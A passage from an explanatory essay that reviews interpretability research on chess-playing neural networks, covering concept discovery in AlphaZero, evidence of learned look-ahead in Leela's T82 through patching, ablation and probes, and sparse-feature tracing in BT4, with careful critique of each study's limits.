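Threats had a clear weight in the second model, so AlphaZero's evaluation varies with them. But this model relates labels computed from the board to the network's final output, without using the network's activations. The network might produce that relationship without using the representation the probe found. Testing whether it uses that representation would require an intervention such as activation patching.

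### Concepts that need a line of play

These probes can also find only concepts that someone has already defined. An Alignment Forum post, *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, raised the concern that the approach would be hard to extend to fuzzier domains where nobody can code the concepts reliably.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues got around this by taking their labels from AlphaZero's search. They wanted to find chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and humans lack, and then teach it to people. They distinguished static concepts, which can be found in a single position, from dynamic concepts, which require a sequence of positions.

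One of their puzzles shows the difference. White has a bishop to develop, and a grandmaster chose e3, a natural square. AlphaZero plays it to g5 first and retreats to e3 only after Black attacks it with a pawn move to h6. Later in the line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works only because the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king, and White would be lost if that pawn were still on its starting square. Black captures the queen on the 10th move, so a label for the first position, such as "has the bishop pair", can't express the reason for the bishop's detour.

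To find dynamic concepts, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's tree search from a position and took the line it preferred, along with a worse line that had a lower value estimate or fewer visits. They then looked for a sparse, non-zero vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t up to T

where z⁺(t) is the network's activations at step t of the good line and z⁻(t) is the same for the bad line. If a good plan avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

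Suppose the network represented each position with only two numbers. On the good line, these are (0.2, 0.9) and then (0.5, 1.1). On the bad line, they are (0.6, 0.3) and then (0.1, 0.4). The vector (0, 1) qualifies because it picks out the second number, which is higher on the good line at both steps. The vector (1, 0) picks out the first number and fails at the first step, because 0.2 is less than 0.6.

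In practice, a vector can fit by accident far more easily, because the last block has 16,384 numbers per position and one search tree supplies only a modest number of inequalities. Schut and colleagues added bad lines that branch off at later steps to narrow the choice of vectors. Finding one that fits is still very weak evidence of a real concept, so the method relies mainly on the filters applied afterwards.

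### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, whose good and bad lines satisfy the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero whose top move matched the final network's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to match the final network's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

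Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student could reach a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. However, the students trained on prototypes also did better on the random positions, so part of the benefit may be that prototypes are good training material in general.

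The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted a set of basis vectors from each group. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's basis vectors reconstructed it more accurately than the human ones did, regardless of how many vectors were used. This eliminated 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

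The novelty measure compares how one network represents positions from two collections of games, so an idea may count as novel even if human players know it, when it seldom appears in their games.

### Four grandmasters

In the last test, Schut and colleagues gave four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, puzzles from three or four concepts each. The grandmasters first attempted a set on their own. They then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, without any description of the concept, and finally attempted new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

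| Grandmaster | Before studying the lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. One grandmaster called an idea useful but "not natural".

Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and the results are too weak to establish much more. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts would have helped rule this out. The researchers think players this experienced are less susceptible to that effect, since they look for unusual ideas all the time, but can't say how large the effect was.

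Some of the concepts are also hard to describe. In a second puzzle for the concept behind the bishop's detour, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that what the puzzles have in common may not be obvious.

### Where the search took place

The external search program did the planning in the lines used to find dynamic concepts, so these concepts are not direct evidence of planning inside the network. The program made the moves, reached each later position and determined which line was better. The activations z⁺(t) represent the position at step t, after the program has played the moves leading to it. A vector that separates good lines from bad ones therefore shows that the network represents positions along good lines differently, but not that it represents any of those later positions when given the starting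 position.

A concept vector might be little more than a compressed result of the search. Schut and colleagues ignored pairs of lines with similar value estimates and visit counts, so the good lines they used generally had a clear advantage over the bad ones. A direction in the activations that tracks which side is doing better could therefore satisfy many of the inequalities without encoding a particular plan. The teachability filter makes this less likely, because the student has to learn specific moves, but doesn't rule it out.

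The student did learn to choose the first move of a long plan in a single forward pass, given only the plan's starting position, including in positions it hadn't trained on. This is amortized planning again, so it doesn't show whether the student looks ahead.

In the earlier, longer version of their work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues went beyond probing by amplifying concept vectors inside the network, which changed the moves its policy chose. This is causal evidence, which McGrath and colleagues didn't have. But the vectors in that test represented human-labelled strategic themes, not particular future moves. Pushing the activations in some direction can also change the output even if the network makes little use of that direction in normal play.

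A more direct experiment on the bishop puzzle would check whether a probe can read the later queen sacrifice from the network's single pass on the position before the bishop moves. If it can, activation patching would show whether the bishop's move to g5 depends on that information. Neither team tried this with AlphaZero, but Jenner and colleagues later did something similar with Leela, combining a probe for the 3rd move with interventions on the network's internal state.

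## What is the evidence that Leela uses future moves?

Jenner and colleagues tested T82 on tactical puzzles, in which the right first move depends on a particular follow-up. They replaced the network's internal state at single squares, cut individual links between squares, and trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. All three methods required knowing beforehand which future move to look for. Most chess positions have no such move, because several plans are reasonable and the opponent has several good replies. The results therefore depend heavily on which positions they chose.

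### Puzzles that a small network fails

Lichess generates its puzzles automatically from human games. In each puzzle, the player to move has an advantage that only one move preserves. Each puzzle also comes with its principal variation, and the team started from 900,000 puzzles whose principal variations are at least three moves long.

In early experiments on tactical puzzles, Jenner and colleagues got noisy results and often small effects. They suspected that a network could solve many of the puzzles by recognising a familiar pattern. To remove the easy ones they used Little Demon 2, a convolutional Leela network with 390,000 parameters, about 280 times smaller than T82. A puzzle stayed in the dataset only if it met all of these conditions:

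- Little Demon 2 gives none of the player's moves in the line more than a 10% probability, so all of them are hard to find.
- T82 gives each of those moves at least 50% when it receives the position in which the move is due.
- Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply is fairly obvious.

If the opponent had two good replies, the player's next move would depend on which one the opponent chose, and there would be no single 3rd move to look for. The condition on T82 has a similar purpose. When T82 fails a puzzle, it may well be following some line internally, but that could be any of many wrong lines, so it would be unclear which 3rd move to look for.

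About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Effects that the team had previously seen in some puzzles now appeared much more reliably. The team chose the cut-offs by judging whether a few puzzles seemed interesting, and didn't adjust the cut-offs to improve later results. Lichess also rates its puzzles for difficulty, but those ratings reflect what humans find hard.

Look-ahead may explain why T82 outperforms a tiny network on the puzzles that pass the filter. But T82 is also 280 times larger and can store far more patterns, so passing the filter doesn't prove that a puzzle requires look-ahead.

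### Boards that differ in one detail

For activation patching, the team needed an altered copy of each puzzle, with one small change that ruins the combination for a reason that is easy to miss. When they took the replacement activations from a random other puzzle instead, many parts of the network seemed important, which didn't help to locate anything.

A program produces candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. A typical position yields a few hundred of them, and the program then narrows them down:

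- T82's probability for the original solution must fall below 10%.
- In Little Demon 2, the log odds of the same move must fall by no more than 0.2, which would take a move from 5% to about 4%. Changes with a bigger effect on the small network tend to be crude, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the landing square.
- The position must not become clearly better for the player. Such changes usually just create a new best move, for example by putting the enemy queen where the player can capture it.

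From the remaining candidates, the program picks the one that changes the small network's move probabilities the least. In the g6 puzzle, this is the change on h6, which barely affects the small network's probability for the knight sacrifice but sharply lowers T82's.

Because the program selects changes that matter to T82, patching is bound to have a large effect somewhere in the network. But the selection does not determine where that effect appears, which is what the experiment measures.

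### The landing square of the 3rd move

The team patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the correct first move fell. In the g6 puzzle, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, which is inevitable because the two inputs differ only on that square. In the last layers, patching g6 has the largest effect, as expected, because the knight move's score depends directly on that square. But in the middle layers, the largest effect comes from patching h4, where the rook will land two moves later, although nothing in the architecture requires this.

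Averages over the whole dataset show the same pattern. At layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14), patching the 3rd move's target square lowers the log odds by 1.88. The team also found the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, leaving out the altered square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. These largest effects average 0.55. This comparison favors the other squares, because the team picked the best one in each puzzle after seeing the effects, whereas the principal variation fixes the 3rd move's target in advance.

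A fall in log odds divides the odds of a move by a fixed factor:

| Fall in log odds | Factor | A move at 50% falls to | A move at 90% falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.7 | 37% | 84% |
| 1.50 | 4.5 | 18% | 67% |
| 1.88 | 6.6 | 13% | 58% |

The filter keeps only puzzles in which T82 initially gives the correct move a probability of at least 50%. The usual illustration, a drop from 50% to 13%, starts at that minimum, so it shows the lowest probability an average-sized effect could produce. If T82 had initially given the knight sacrifice 90%, the same effect would leave it at 58%, and T82 would still play it.

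The input at h4 is the same on both boards. If patching h4 at layer 10 changes the output, earlier layers must have moved information about h6 to h4, and later layers must use the result when they score a knight move to g6. This is what we would expect if T82 computes at h4 whether the rook's move there succeeds.

Another possible explanation is that h4 is simply a busy square close to the enemy king, and busy squares matter in any tactical position. When Filan asked how to interpret such effects in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview for the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Jenner thought it unlikely that squares like h4 are important only for heuristic reasons, since on average they matter more than even the most important other square in each position. This is a good reply to the busy-square explanation, but it doesn't rule out a stored pattern that includes h4 as one of its conditions.

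The same experiment found little at the squares where future moves start, such as d4 for the rook. It also found little at the 2nd move's target square when that differs from the 1st move's. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why target squares matter more in T82. They suggest two possible reasons for the weak result at the 2nd move's target. The replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious, so T82 may need little computation to find them. Also, removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the 1st move any worse. For example, if Black couldn't capture the knight on g6, White's knight move would still be good.

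Patching gave similar results when the team measured T82's predicted log odds of a win instead of its log odds for the correct move. They expected this because the two outputs share almost all of the network, so the result adds only a little independent support. It does suggest that the information on h4 contributes to T82's evaluation of the position as well as to its score for one move.

### Large effects in some puzzles, none in others

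Jenner told Filan that the effects behind the 1.88 average tend to be large where they occur but don't occur consistently. In a puzzle where T82 gives the best move a 50% or 60% probability, a very small intervention often lowers that to 10% or less, while an equally small intervention at a random place does nothing. In some puzzles, even after all the filtering, the interventions had essentially no effect.

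The team examined some of these puzzles by hand and could often see why T82 might not need the future move. Jenner conceded that these after-the-fact explanations perhaps shouldn't convince readers. They probably shouldn't, at least without a rule that predicts in advance which puzzles will show an effect. The error bars don't help either, because they cover only statistical uncertainty, which is tiny with 22,500 puzzles (1.88 ± 0.04). The team acknowledges in the paper's appendix that unknown systematic errors could be much larger.

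### A head that links the 3rd move to the 1st

Some attention head has to carry the information on h4 to the squares that determine the knight move's score. The team patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn to find out which one does. Head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

In attention head L12H12, the weight from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square was often large. It was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8% of puzzles. If the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares, that would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles.

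The paper describes this head as moving information "backward in time", which refers to the order of moves on the board. Inside the network, the information goes from h4 to g6 during layer 12.

To test whether T82 depends on this link, they set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same head together had a much smaller effect. This comparison matters because any ablation puts a network in a state that did not occur in training, and zeroing 4,095 weights should disturb it more than zeroing one.

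L12H12 is also in the layer where information would have to move from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. The 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move's matters more from layer 12 onwards.

The team found this number, one of 1.5 million, by looking for the head with the biggest effect. With thousands of puzzles, luck in picking the best of 360 heads can't produce a difference this large. The more serious limit is that the fall is less than 1.5 in most of the puzzles, so T82 must either have other routes from the 3rd move to the 1st or manage without that information. Sandmann and colleagues later found one such route, a head in layer 13 that partly backs up L12H12, although they showed this in puzzles that T82 gets wrong.

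### Heads that follow the moves of the pieces

Many of T82's other heads have tables that resemble the moves of one type of piece. In a knight head, each square exchanges information mainly with squares a knight's move away. Jenner and colleagues inspected tables in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers. They found only a few queen heads, and suspect that T82 combines rook and bishop heads instead. Pawns capture differently from how they move, and separate heads seem to handle moves and captures.

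These piece-movement heads could help T82 compute the consequences of a future move. Once h4 carries the information that a rook will land there, a rook head could pass that information to the squares the rook would attack from h4, including the black king's square.

The team tested this by cutting the links that lead out of the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that makes the 3rd move. For a rook move from d4 to h4, they would cut the links from h4 to every square except d4 in all 29 rook heads. They kept the link to d4 so that T82 could still represent the move itself. For this experiment they used only puzzles whose lines continue beyond the 3rd move, so that there were consequences left to work out. The g6 puzzle illustrates the method, but it wouldn't have been included because it ends in mate on the 3rd move.

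In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. The same ablation had little effect in the heads for other types of piece or on a random square.

Cutting links from h4 in bishop heads does little damage, and so does cutting links from a random square in rook heads. The damage is large only when the links are cut from h4 in rook heads, even though no rook stands on h4 in the starting position. A calculation that used only the pieces' current positions would be less likely to depend on that combination.

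The 60% isn't comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because this ablation removes far more weights, about 1,800 for a rook move instead of one. Jenner and colleagues also point out that the heads probably serve simpler purposes unrelated to future moves, so some of the damage may come from disrupting those.

### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

The interventions show that T82 depends on whatever is on h4, but they don't show that the activations encode the rook's move there. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that finds the 3rd move in two steps. It starts from the 1st move's target square, t₁, which T82's own output supplies, and gives every square y a probability of being the 3rd move's target, t₃:

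P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [(U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c]

Here h_y is the list of 768 numbers on square y after a given layer. U and V are learned matrices that each reduce such a list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned bias. The dot product gives each square a score, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, if h4 scored 6 and every other square scored 0, h4 would get a probability of 86%.

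A matching formula, with its own matrices, then finds the square s₃ from which the piece comes:

P(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax over y of [(U′ h_y) · (V′ h_t₃) + c′]

This is called a bilinear probe because the score is linear in each of the two lists separately. Its design copies the way L12H12 computes its own weights, by reducing the lists on two squares to 32 numbers each and taking the dot product. (T82 also adds a correction to each attention score, computed from the whole board, which would be much harder to analyse. The probe works without it.)

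The team trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose through the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of T82 with random weights, so most of the accuracy must come from what the network learned in training.

The probe's 92% accuracy applies to a favourable set of puzzles. The opponent has no real choice of replies in these puzzles, and if they did, no probe could reliably predict the 3rd move. The filter also keeps only puzzles where T82 gives the 3rd move a probability of at least 50% once it reaches that position. But the probe predicts the move from T82's single pass on the starting position, two moves earlier.

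Jenner told Filan that if the team had only the probe, he would be "pretty worried" about making any claims about the mechanism. The interventions provide causal evidence, but they are less obviously connected to look-ahead than the probe is. Jenner argues that a future move is "the only explanation we can come up with" for why these particular squares and links matter so much.

I think that is a reasonable argument, but one experiment would have made it much stronger.

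The team could subtract only the probe's direction from the activations and check whether T82 stops playing the sacrifice. Jenner said that subtracting this direction often harms T82's play, but that random changes to the activations can do similar harm, so the result isn't specific. A stronger test would be to write a different 3rd move into the activations and check whether T82 switches to the 1st move that prepares it. Jenner had no such results. The evidence that T82 represents the 3rd move and the evidence that it uses the 3rd move's square therefore come from separate experiments, which agree on the location but don't manipulate the same representation.

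### Mostly sacrifices

In 83% of the puzzles that Little Demon 2 fails, the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it, as with the knight on g6. The figure is 47% in the original 900,000 puzzles. Sacrifices are presumably harder for a weak network, so the filtered set contains a higher proportion of them than a random sample would.

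This matters because the results are weaker in the remaining 17% of puzzles, roughly 3,800, where the two moves land on different squares. Jenner and colleagues repeated every experiment on these puzzles. Patching, the piece-movement ablation and the probe showed the same general pattern with smaller effects. The pattern did not hold for L12H12, where zeroing the single link from the 3rd move to the 1st did less damage than zeroing the other 4,095 weights.

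One possible explanation is that the link leads to the 2nd move's target square, not the 1st's. The two can't be told apart when both moves land on g6. But in puzzles where the squares differ, cutting the link from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd move's target had an even smaller effect. L12H12 may do something else in such positions.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) supports that reading by dividing the same dataset more finely, according to which moves land on the same square. When the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere, patching L12H12 lowers the log odds by 0.73, the largest effect of any head. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 have larger effects than L12H12. When all three land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

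So the best-understood link in T82's look-ahead seems to be used mainly in one kind of tactic. This counts against treating L12H12 as a step in an all-purpose search, because a general search procedure would treat a capture like any other reply and wouldn't obviously need separate heads for it. This specialisation doesn't rule out a more general mechanism elsewhere in the network, especially since the 3rd move's square still matters somewhat in the other puzzles.

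### Repeating the experiments on the original network

The team ran these experiments on the fine-tuned T82, which ignores earlier board positions but is as strong as the original on the puzzles and in games against it. Fine-tuning could still have changed how the network works.

Sandmann and colleagues removed most of this doubt by repeating all three kinds of experiment on the original T82. They gave each altered board the move history of its unaltered version. This makes the input slightly unnatural, because no legal move leads from the last recorded position to the altered one, but other ways of handling the history gave qualitatively the same results.

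Their filtering left 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves. They describe stricter cut-offs than the original paper (less than 5% for the 1st move and more than 70% for the reply), so the two sets may not match exactly. The program found a suitable altered board for 87.6% of the puzzles. After they dropped puzzles in which the squares of interest overlapped, 12,080 remained for patching. The 3rd move's target square again stood out in the middle layers, and the probe reached 90%.

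The repeat experiment used the original team's code and the same small network, so it can't reveal problems with the choice of puzzles. But it does make fine-tuning an unlikely explanation for the findings.

### The opponent's reply

Look-ahead in chess normally has to include the opponent's moves. The evidence from T82 mostly concerns the player's own next move, and neither patching nor ablation shows a clear separate role for the 2nd move, which is the opponent's reply.

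T82 seems to have information about the opponent's reply. Cruz could read the 2nd move's target square with a probe, though patching found no significant direct effect when that square differed from the others. Jenner and colleagues also noticed a head whose weights seem to pick out likely moves by the opponent, but they didn't develop the observation enough to include it in their paper.

The dataset makes it hard to tell whether T82 really considers what the opponent will do. The filter keeps only puzzles with an obvious reply, so T82 could assume that reply and still solve them. A better test would use positions in which the natural reply loses but a surprising one refutes the combination, because T82 would have to find the surprising reply to avoid the mistake. The filter removes most such positions, since it requires the small network to give the reply a probability of at least 50%.

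### From future moves to an algorithm

Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know what algorithm T82 runs. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan. T82 might work backwards from a desirable checkmate to a move that prepares it, or it might take each candidate move, work out a good follow-up, and use that to evaluate the candidate. The experiments don't distinguish between these. The second is closer to what an external search program does, and it seems easier to use for another goal because it separates finding a line of moves from judging it.

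The experiments also don't show that T82 represents future positions. The team's first idea was to probe for them, but this was difficult. A linear probe works only if its labels describe the board in roughly the form that the network uses, and nobody knew what that form was. Several future positions may also be plausible at once, and T82 might represent only the most likely one, or a different one for each candidate move. Future moves were an easier target, but a network could represent "rook to h4" without constructing the board on which the pawn has left h7.

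Jenner and colleagues report, from informal observation, that the look-ahead mechanisms are much less common in random positions than in puzzles. Jenner adds that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions, which build up over a game. In the interview with Filan, he guessed that look-ahead always runs to some extent, because circuits are probably hard to switch off completely, and that in easy positions simpler heuristics have already determined the move. If that's right, cutting the links in an easy position would change nothing, and these methods would miss look-ahead that was taking place.

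Because the experiments used only positions with a single winning line, they also could not test whether T82 compares lines. Jenner tried a few positions with two winning first moves and saw hints that T82 takes both into account, but the team never tested this systematically.

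## How far does Leela look, and does it weigh more than one line?

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play as far as the 3rd move. Cruz applied their methods to the same fine-tuned copy of T82, looked for the 5th and 7th moves as well, and then tried puzzles with two good lines. In 2026 another group analyzed BT4 with a method that doesn't require knowing beforehand which future move to look for. Cruz and the 2026 group both report that Leela handles several candidate moves at once. It is harder to establish whether Leela compares the lines that follow from those moves.

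### Sorting puzzles by where the moves land

T82's behavior varies so much between kinds of puzzle that Cruz gave each kind a label. The first move's target square is numbered 1, and each new target square gets the next number. In the knight sacrifice, the moves land on g6, g6 and h4, so it is a 112 puzzle. If Black had replied on some other square, it would be a 123 puzzle. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent twice captures the piece that has just moved, and the player's last move lands on a new square.

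The labels don't include the squares where pieces start. Cruz split the 112 puzzles by starting squares and got similar patching results in each group.

Three patterns matter most, and each can occur at any of the player's turns:

| Pattern | What happens | At moves 1–3 | At moves 3–5 | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
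| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The opponent replies on a new square, and the player captures there | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

Cruz doesn't explain this order. Perhaps the last move of an ACC sequence is often a plain capture, which T82 wouldn't need to work out in advance.

### The 5th and 7th moves

For the 5th move, Cruz used the longer puzzles in the original dataset. Patching the 5th move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct first move in most types of puzzle. The effect is clear in 11223 puzzles and barely visible in 11233 puzzles. Patching the 3rd move's target square also has a larger effect in 11223 puzzles than in 11233 puzzles.

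Testing the 7th move required a new set of about 2,200 puzzles with looser filters. The small network could give the 1st move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be obvious. Patching the 7th move's square had a small effect in most puzzle types. The effect was still smallest in ACC puzzles, but it was about the same for the other two patterns. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is close to the limit of T82's look-ahead.

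Probing gives similar results. In 1123456 puzzles, probe accuracy falls with each further move, and for the 7th move it is only slightly higher than for probes on a network with random weights. Accuracy also drops sharply after the last layer, probably because the network no longer needs the future moves to produce its outputs.

In 12345 puzzles, the probe predicts the 4th move (the opponent's) less accurately than the 5th (the player's). This would be odd if T82 worked forwards one move at a time, since the 5th move normally depends on the 4th. But the filter requires an obvious reply only at the 2nd move, so the 4th may just be less predictable.

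Cruz's abstract overstates the results when it describes T82 as processing information about board states "up to seven moves ahead". The experiments concern target squares, not boards, and the evidence for the 7th move (the player's fourth action) is weak. It is much stronger for the 5th move, at least in some kinds of tactic.

### Different heads for different tactics

L12H12, the head that links h4 to g6 in the example puzzle, also works over longer distances. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the 5th move's target square to the target squares of the 3rd and 1st moves. In some 7-move puzzles, it helps slightly to carry information from the 7th move's target square to the 1st's. Cruz suggests that the head responds to the AAC pattern anywhere in the line, and more weakly to ABC.

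12334 and 12344 puzzles are exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, L12H12 carries information from the 3rd move, although the last three moves form an AAC pattern and it should therefore mainly carry information from the 5th. In 12344 puzzles, it seems to do something else entirely.

Using the same head for different distances is more efficient than storing a separate rule for each, and it looks a little like a repeating procedure. However, L12H12 can act only once in a forward pass. If it moves information from the 5th move's square to the 3rd's, it can't then pass the result on to the 1st, because all the heads in a layer receive the same input. A second step would need a head in a later layer. L13H3, in the next layer, carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's in 11223 puzzles, so the two heads could form a chain. Cruz didn't test whether they do. It would be a good experiment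 because a tree search also passes results back one turn at a time.

Another head, L12H17, matters mainly in longer puzzles. It takes over from L12H12 when the fifth move returns to the first move's destination square, as in the pattern 11231.

Head L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more in lines that don't. A reusable search would probably follow moves in the same way whatever the line leads to. But forced mates allow fewer replies than other tactics, so the heads may be responding to that rather than to checkmate itself.

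### Six hundred puzzles with two good lines

To test whether T82 looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz searched about 4 million Lichess puzzles for positions where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Within each line, T82 also had to give the second and third moves at least 70% when they came up. One line had to be the principal variation, neither could be a quick mate, and the first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions.

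Cruz chose altered boards that make the first moves of both lines, A and B, worse, so that the alteration wouldn't favour either line. Patching then replaced T82's internal state at one square of one line, such as the target square of the 3rd move in line B.

Patching the first square of line B consistently raised the log odds of line A's first move, and patching A's first square did the same for B's first move. Patching B's third square often raised the log odds of A's first move too. Cruz writes that damaging one line often leads T82 to pick the other, but reports only changes in log odds, not how often the top move switched. The four puzzle types also have only 36, 111, 49 and 71 examples.

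A's log odds can rise without T82 comparing any lines. Its probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering B's probability raises the total for the other moves, which include A. Suppose A has 48%, B has 42% and all other moves share 10%. If a patch lowers B's score by 1 and leaves the other scores alone, B falls to 21% and A rises to 65%. A's log odds have gone up by 0.71, although nothing about line A has changed.

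The result for the third square suggests that the score of B's first move depends on the square where B's follow-up would land, even when T82 slightly prefers A. T82 therefore seems to look ahead along both lines. If it looked ahead only along the line it preferred, disrupting B's third square would not affect the score of B's first move.

L12H12 appears to handle the two lines separately, carrying information from the third square to the first within each. Cruz found links between the lines only in mating puzzles. No Lichess puzzle had two different first moves that both led to mate in the 112 pattern, so Cruz made some by hand. In these puzzles, L12H12 also linked the third square of one line to the first square of the other. The positions are strange, though, and T82 sometimes played neither mate.

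Jenner described a more direct test to Filan. It used a few puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a mating sequence. T82's evaluation of the position stayed high when the team intervened on one of the moves, but when they intervened on both, it fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Jenner compared this to a logical "or" or to taking a maximum, as a search would.

The evaluation covers the whole position, so competition between moves for probability can't explain that result, but a simple sum might. Suppose each mating line adds 4 to the log odds of winning, starting from −2. T82 would then predict a 99.8% chance of winning with both lines, 88% with one, and 12% with neither. Removing one line would have a small effect and removing both a large one, even though the network only adds their contributions. Measuring the effects in log odds would help to show whether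 the network is only adding. The team never turned the trial into a full experiment, partly because such puzzles are hard to find automatically.

### Splitting BT4 into readable features

Patching a square shows that something important is there, but not what it is. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to break all of BT4's computation into pieces that a person can read.

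A single neuron usually responds to a jumble of unrelated things. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a sparse replacement for each part of each layer, which imitates that part using only a few active units at a time. For the small network that processes each square separately, the replacement is called a transcoder:

z = Top-K(W x + b)

ŷ = D z + d

Here x is the list of 1,024 numbers for one square. The first line turns it into 16,384 features and sets all but the 30 largest to zero. The second rebuilds the output ŷ from those 30, each of which contributes its own fixed list of numbers multiplied by how active the feature is. A similar replacement for attention gives each feature its own table of links between squares, so you can see which square the information came from.

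The researchers trained the replacements on about 12.5 million Lichess positions. Chess players rated the transcoder features 4.15 out of 5 for consistency and the attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for ordinary neurons. The researchers also used a program to test some of the feature labels. A feature labelled as a knight's possible moves passed every time, but one labelled as the square where the player's queen or rook gives mate passed 64.5% of the time, even though the test required only check, not mate.

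The replacements leave out part of what BT4 computes. They explain more than 60% of the variance in every part of the network, but they do worst for attention in the middle layers. In T82, the 3rd move's square starts to matter in the middle layers, so the features could be missing a good deal of look-ahead.

To build what they call a reasoning pathway for a move, Lin and colleagues:

1. switch off each active feature in turn, by subtracting its contribution from BT4's internal state, and record how far the move's probability changes;
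2. keep the features with the largest effects (200 in the case studies);
3. switch off each of these again and measure the change in every later one, keeping a link if the change is more than 10%.

For example, if switching off a bishop feature lowers a later queen feature from 2.0 to 1.5, the change is 25% and the link stays. The links are causal because they come from interventions on BT4 itself, but the labels on the features are the researchers' interpretation.

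### A mate in one that BT4 nearly misses

The main example is a position where White's queen can capture a pawn on h7 with checkmate. The queen stands on h3, and a bishop on d3 would protect it on h7. Black's rook on f7 would guard the pawn if Black's knight on g7 weren't in the way. BT4 gives the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for another queen move. This is a rare failure, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

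The pathway for the mate includes three features that carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7, in layers 1, 7 and 8. It also includes a feature that marks squares guarded by an enemy rook along its rank, which is active on g7 but not on h7. Lin and colleagues tested these and then looked for the cause of BT4's hesitation:

| Intervention | Probability of the mate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the links from d3 to h7 in the three bishop features | 23.4% |
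| Subtract the three bishop features at double strength | 0.7% |
| Copy the rook feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Take White's pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |
| Switch off the feature that detects the g2 pawn | 90.6% |

The rook result is the most convincing. Marking h7 as guarded makes the mate much less likely, as it should if BT4 uses that feature to check whether the capture works. The bishop result is weaker than it looks. Cutting the links causes a drop of only about five percentage points. Lin and colleagues attribute the small drop to other layers carrying the same information. Subtracting a feature at double strength removes it and also pushes the network in the opposite direction, so the collapse to 0.7% is less informative about how much BT4 normally relies on the bishop.

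Removing the g2 pawn adds about 63 percentage points to the mate, even though the pawn's only role is to protect the queen on h3. Lin and colleagues argue that BT4 rates its queen and king as secure and so plays too cautiously. Their evidence is that switching off the pawn feature weakens a feature linked to queen exchanges by 37%. But suppressing that feature directly added only 3.6 percentage points to the mate, so most of the pawn's effect remains unexplained.

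None of this requires looking ahead beyond the move itself. Which pieces guard h7 is a fact about the current position, much like the mate threats that McGrath and colleagues could read from AlphaZero.

### The knight sacrifice again

An appendix applies the method to a mate in two. The key moves, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4, are the same as in Jenner and colleagues' puzzle. In the pathway for the knight move, a group of rook-attack features is active on h4, and an attention feature in the last layer carries information from there to g6. Another feature on g6 indicates that the h7 pawn guards the square.

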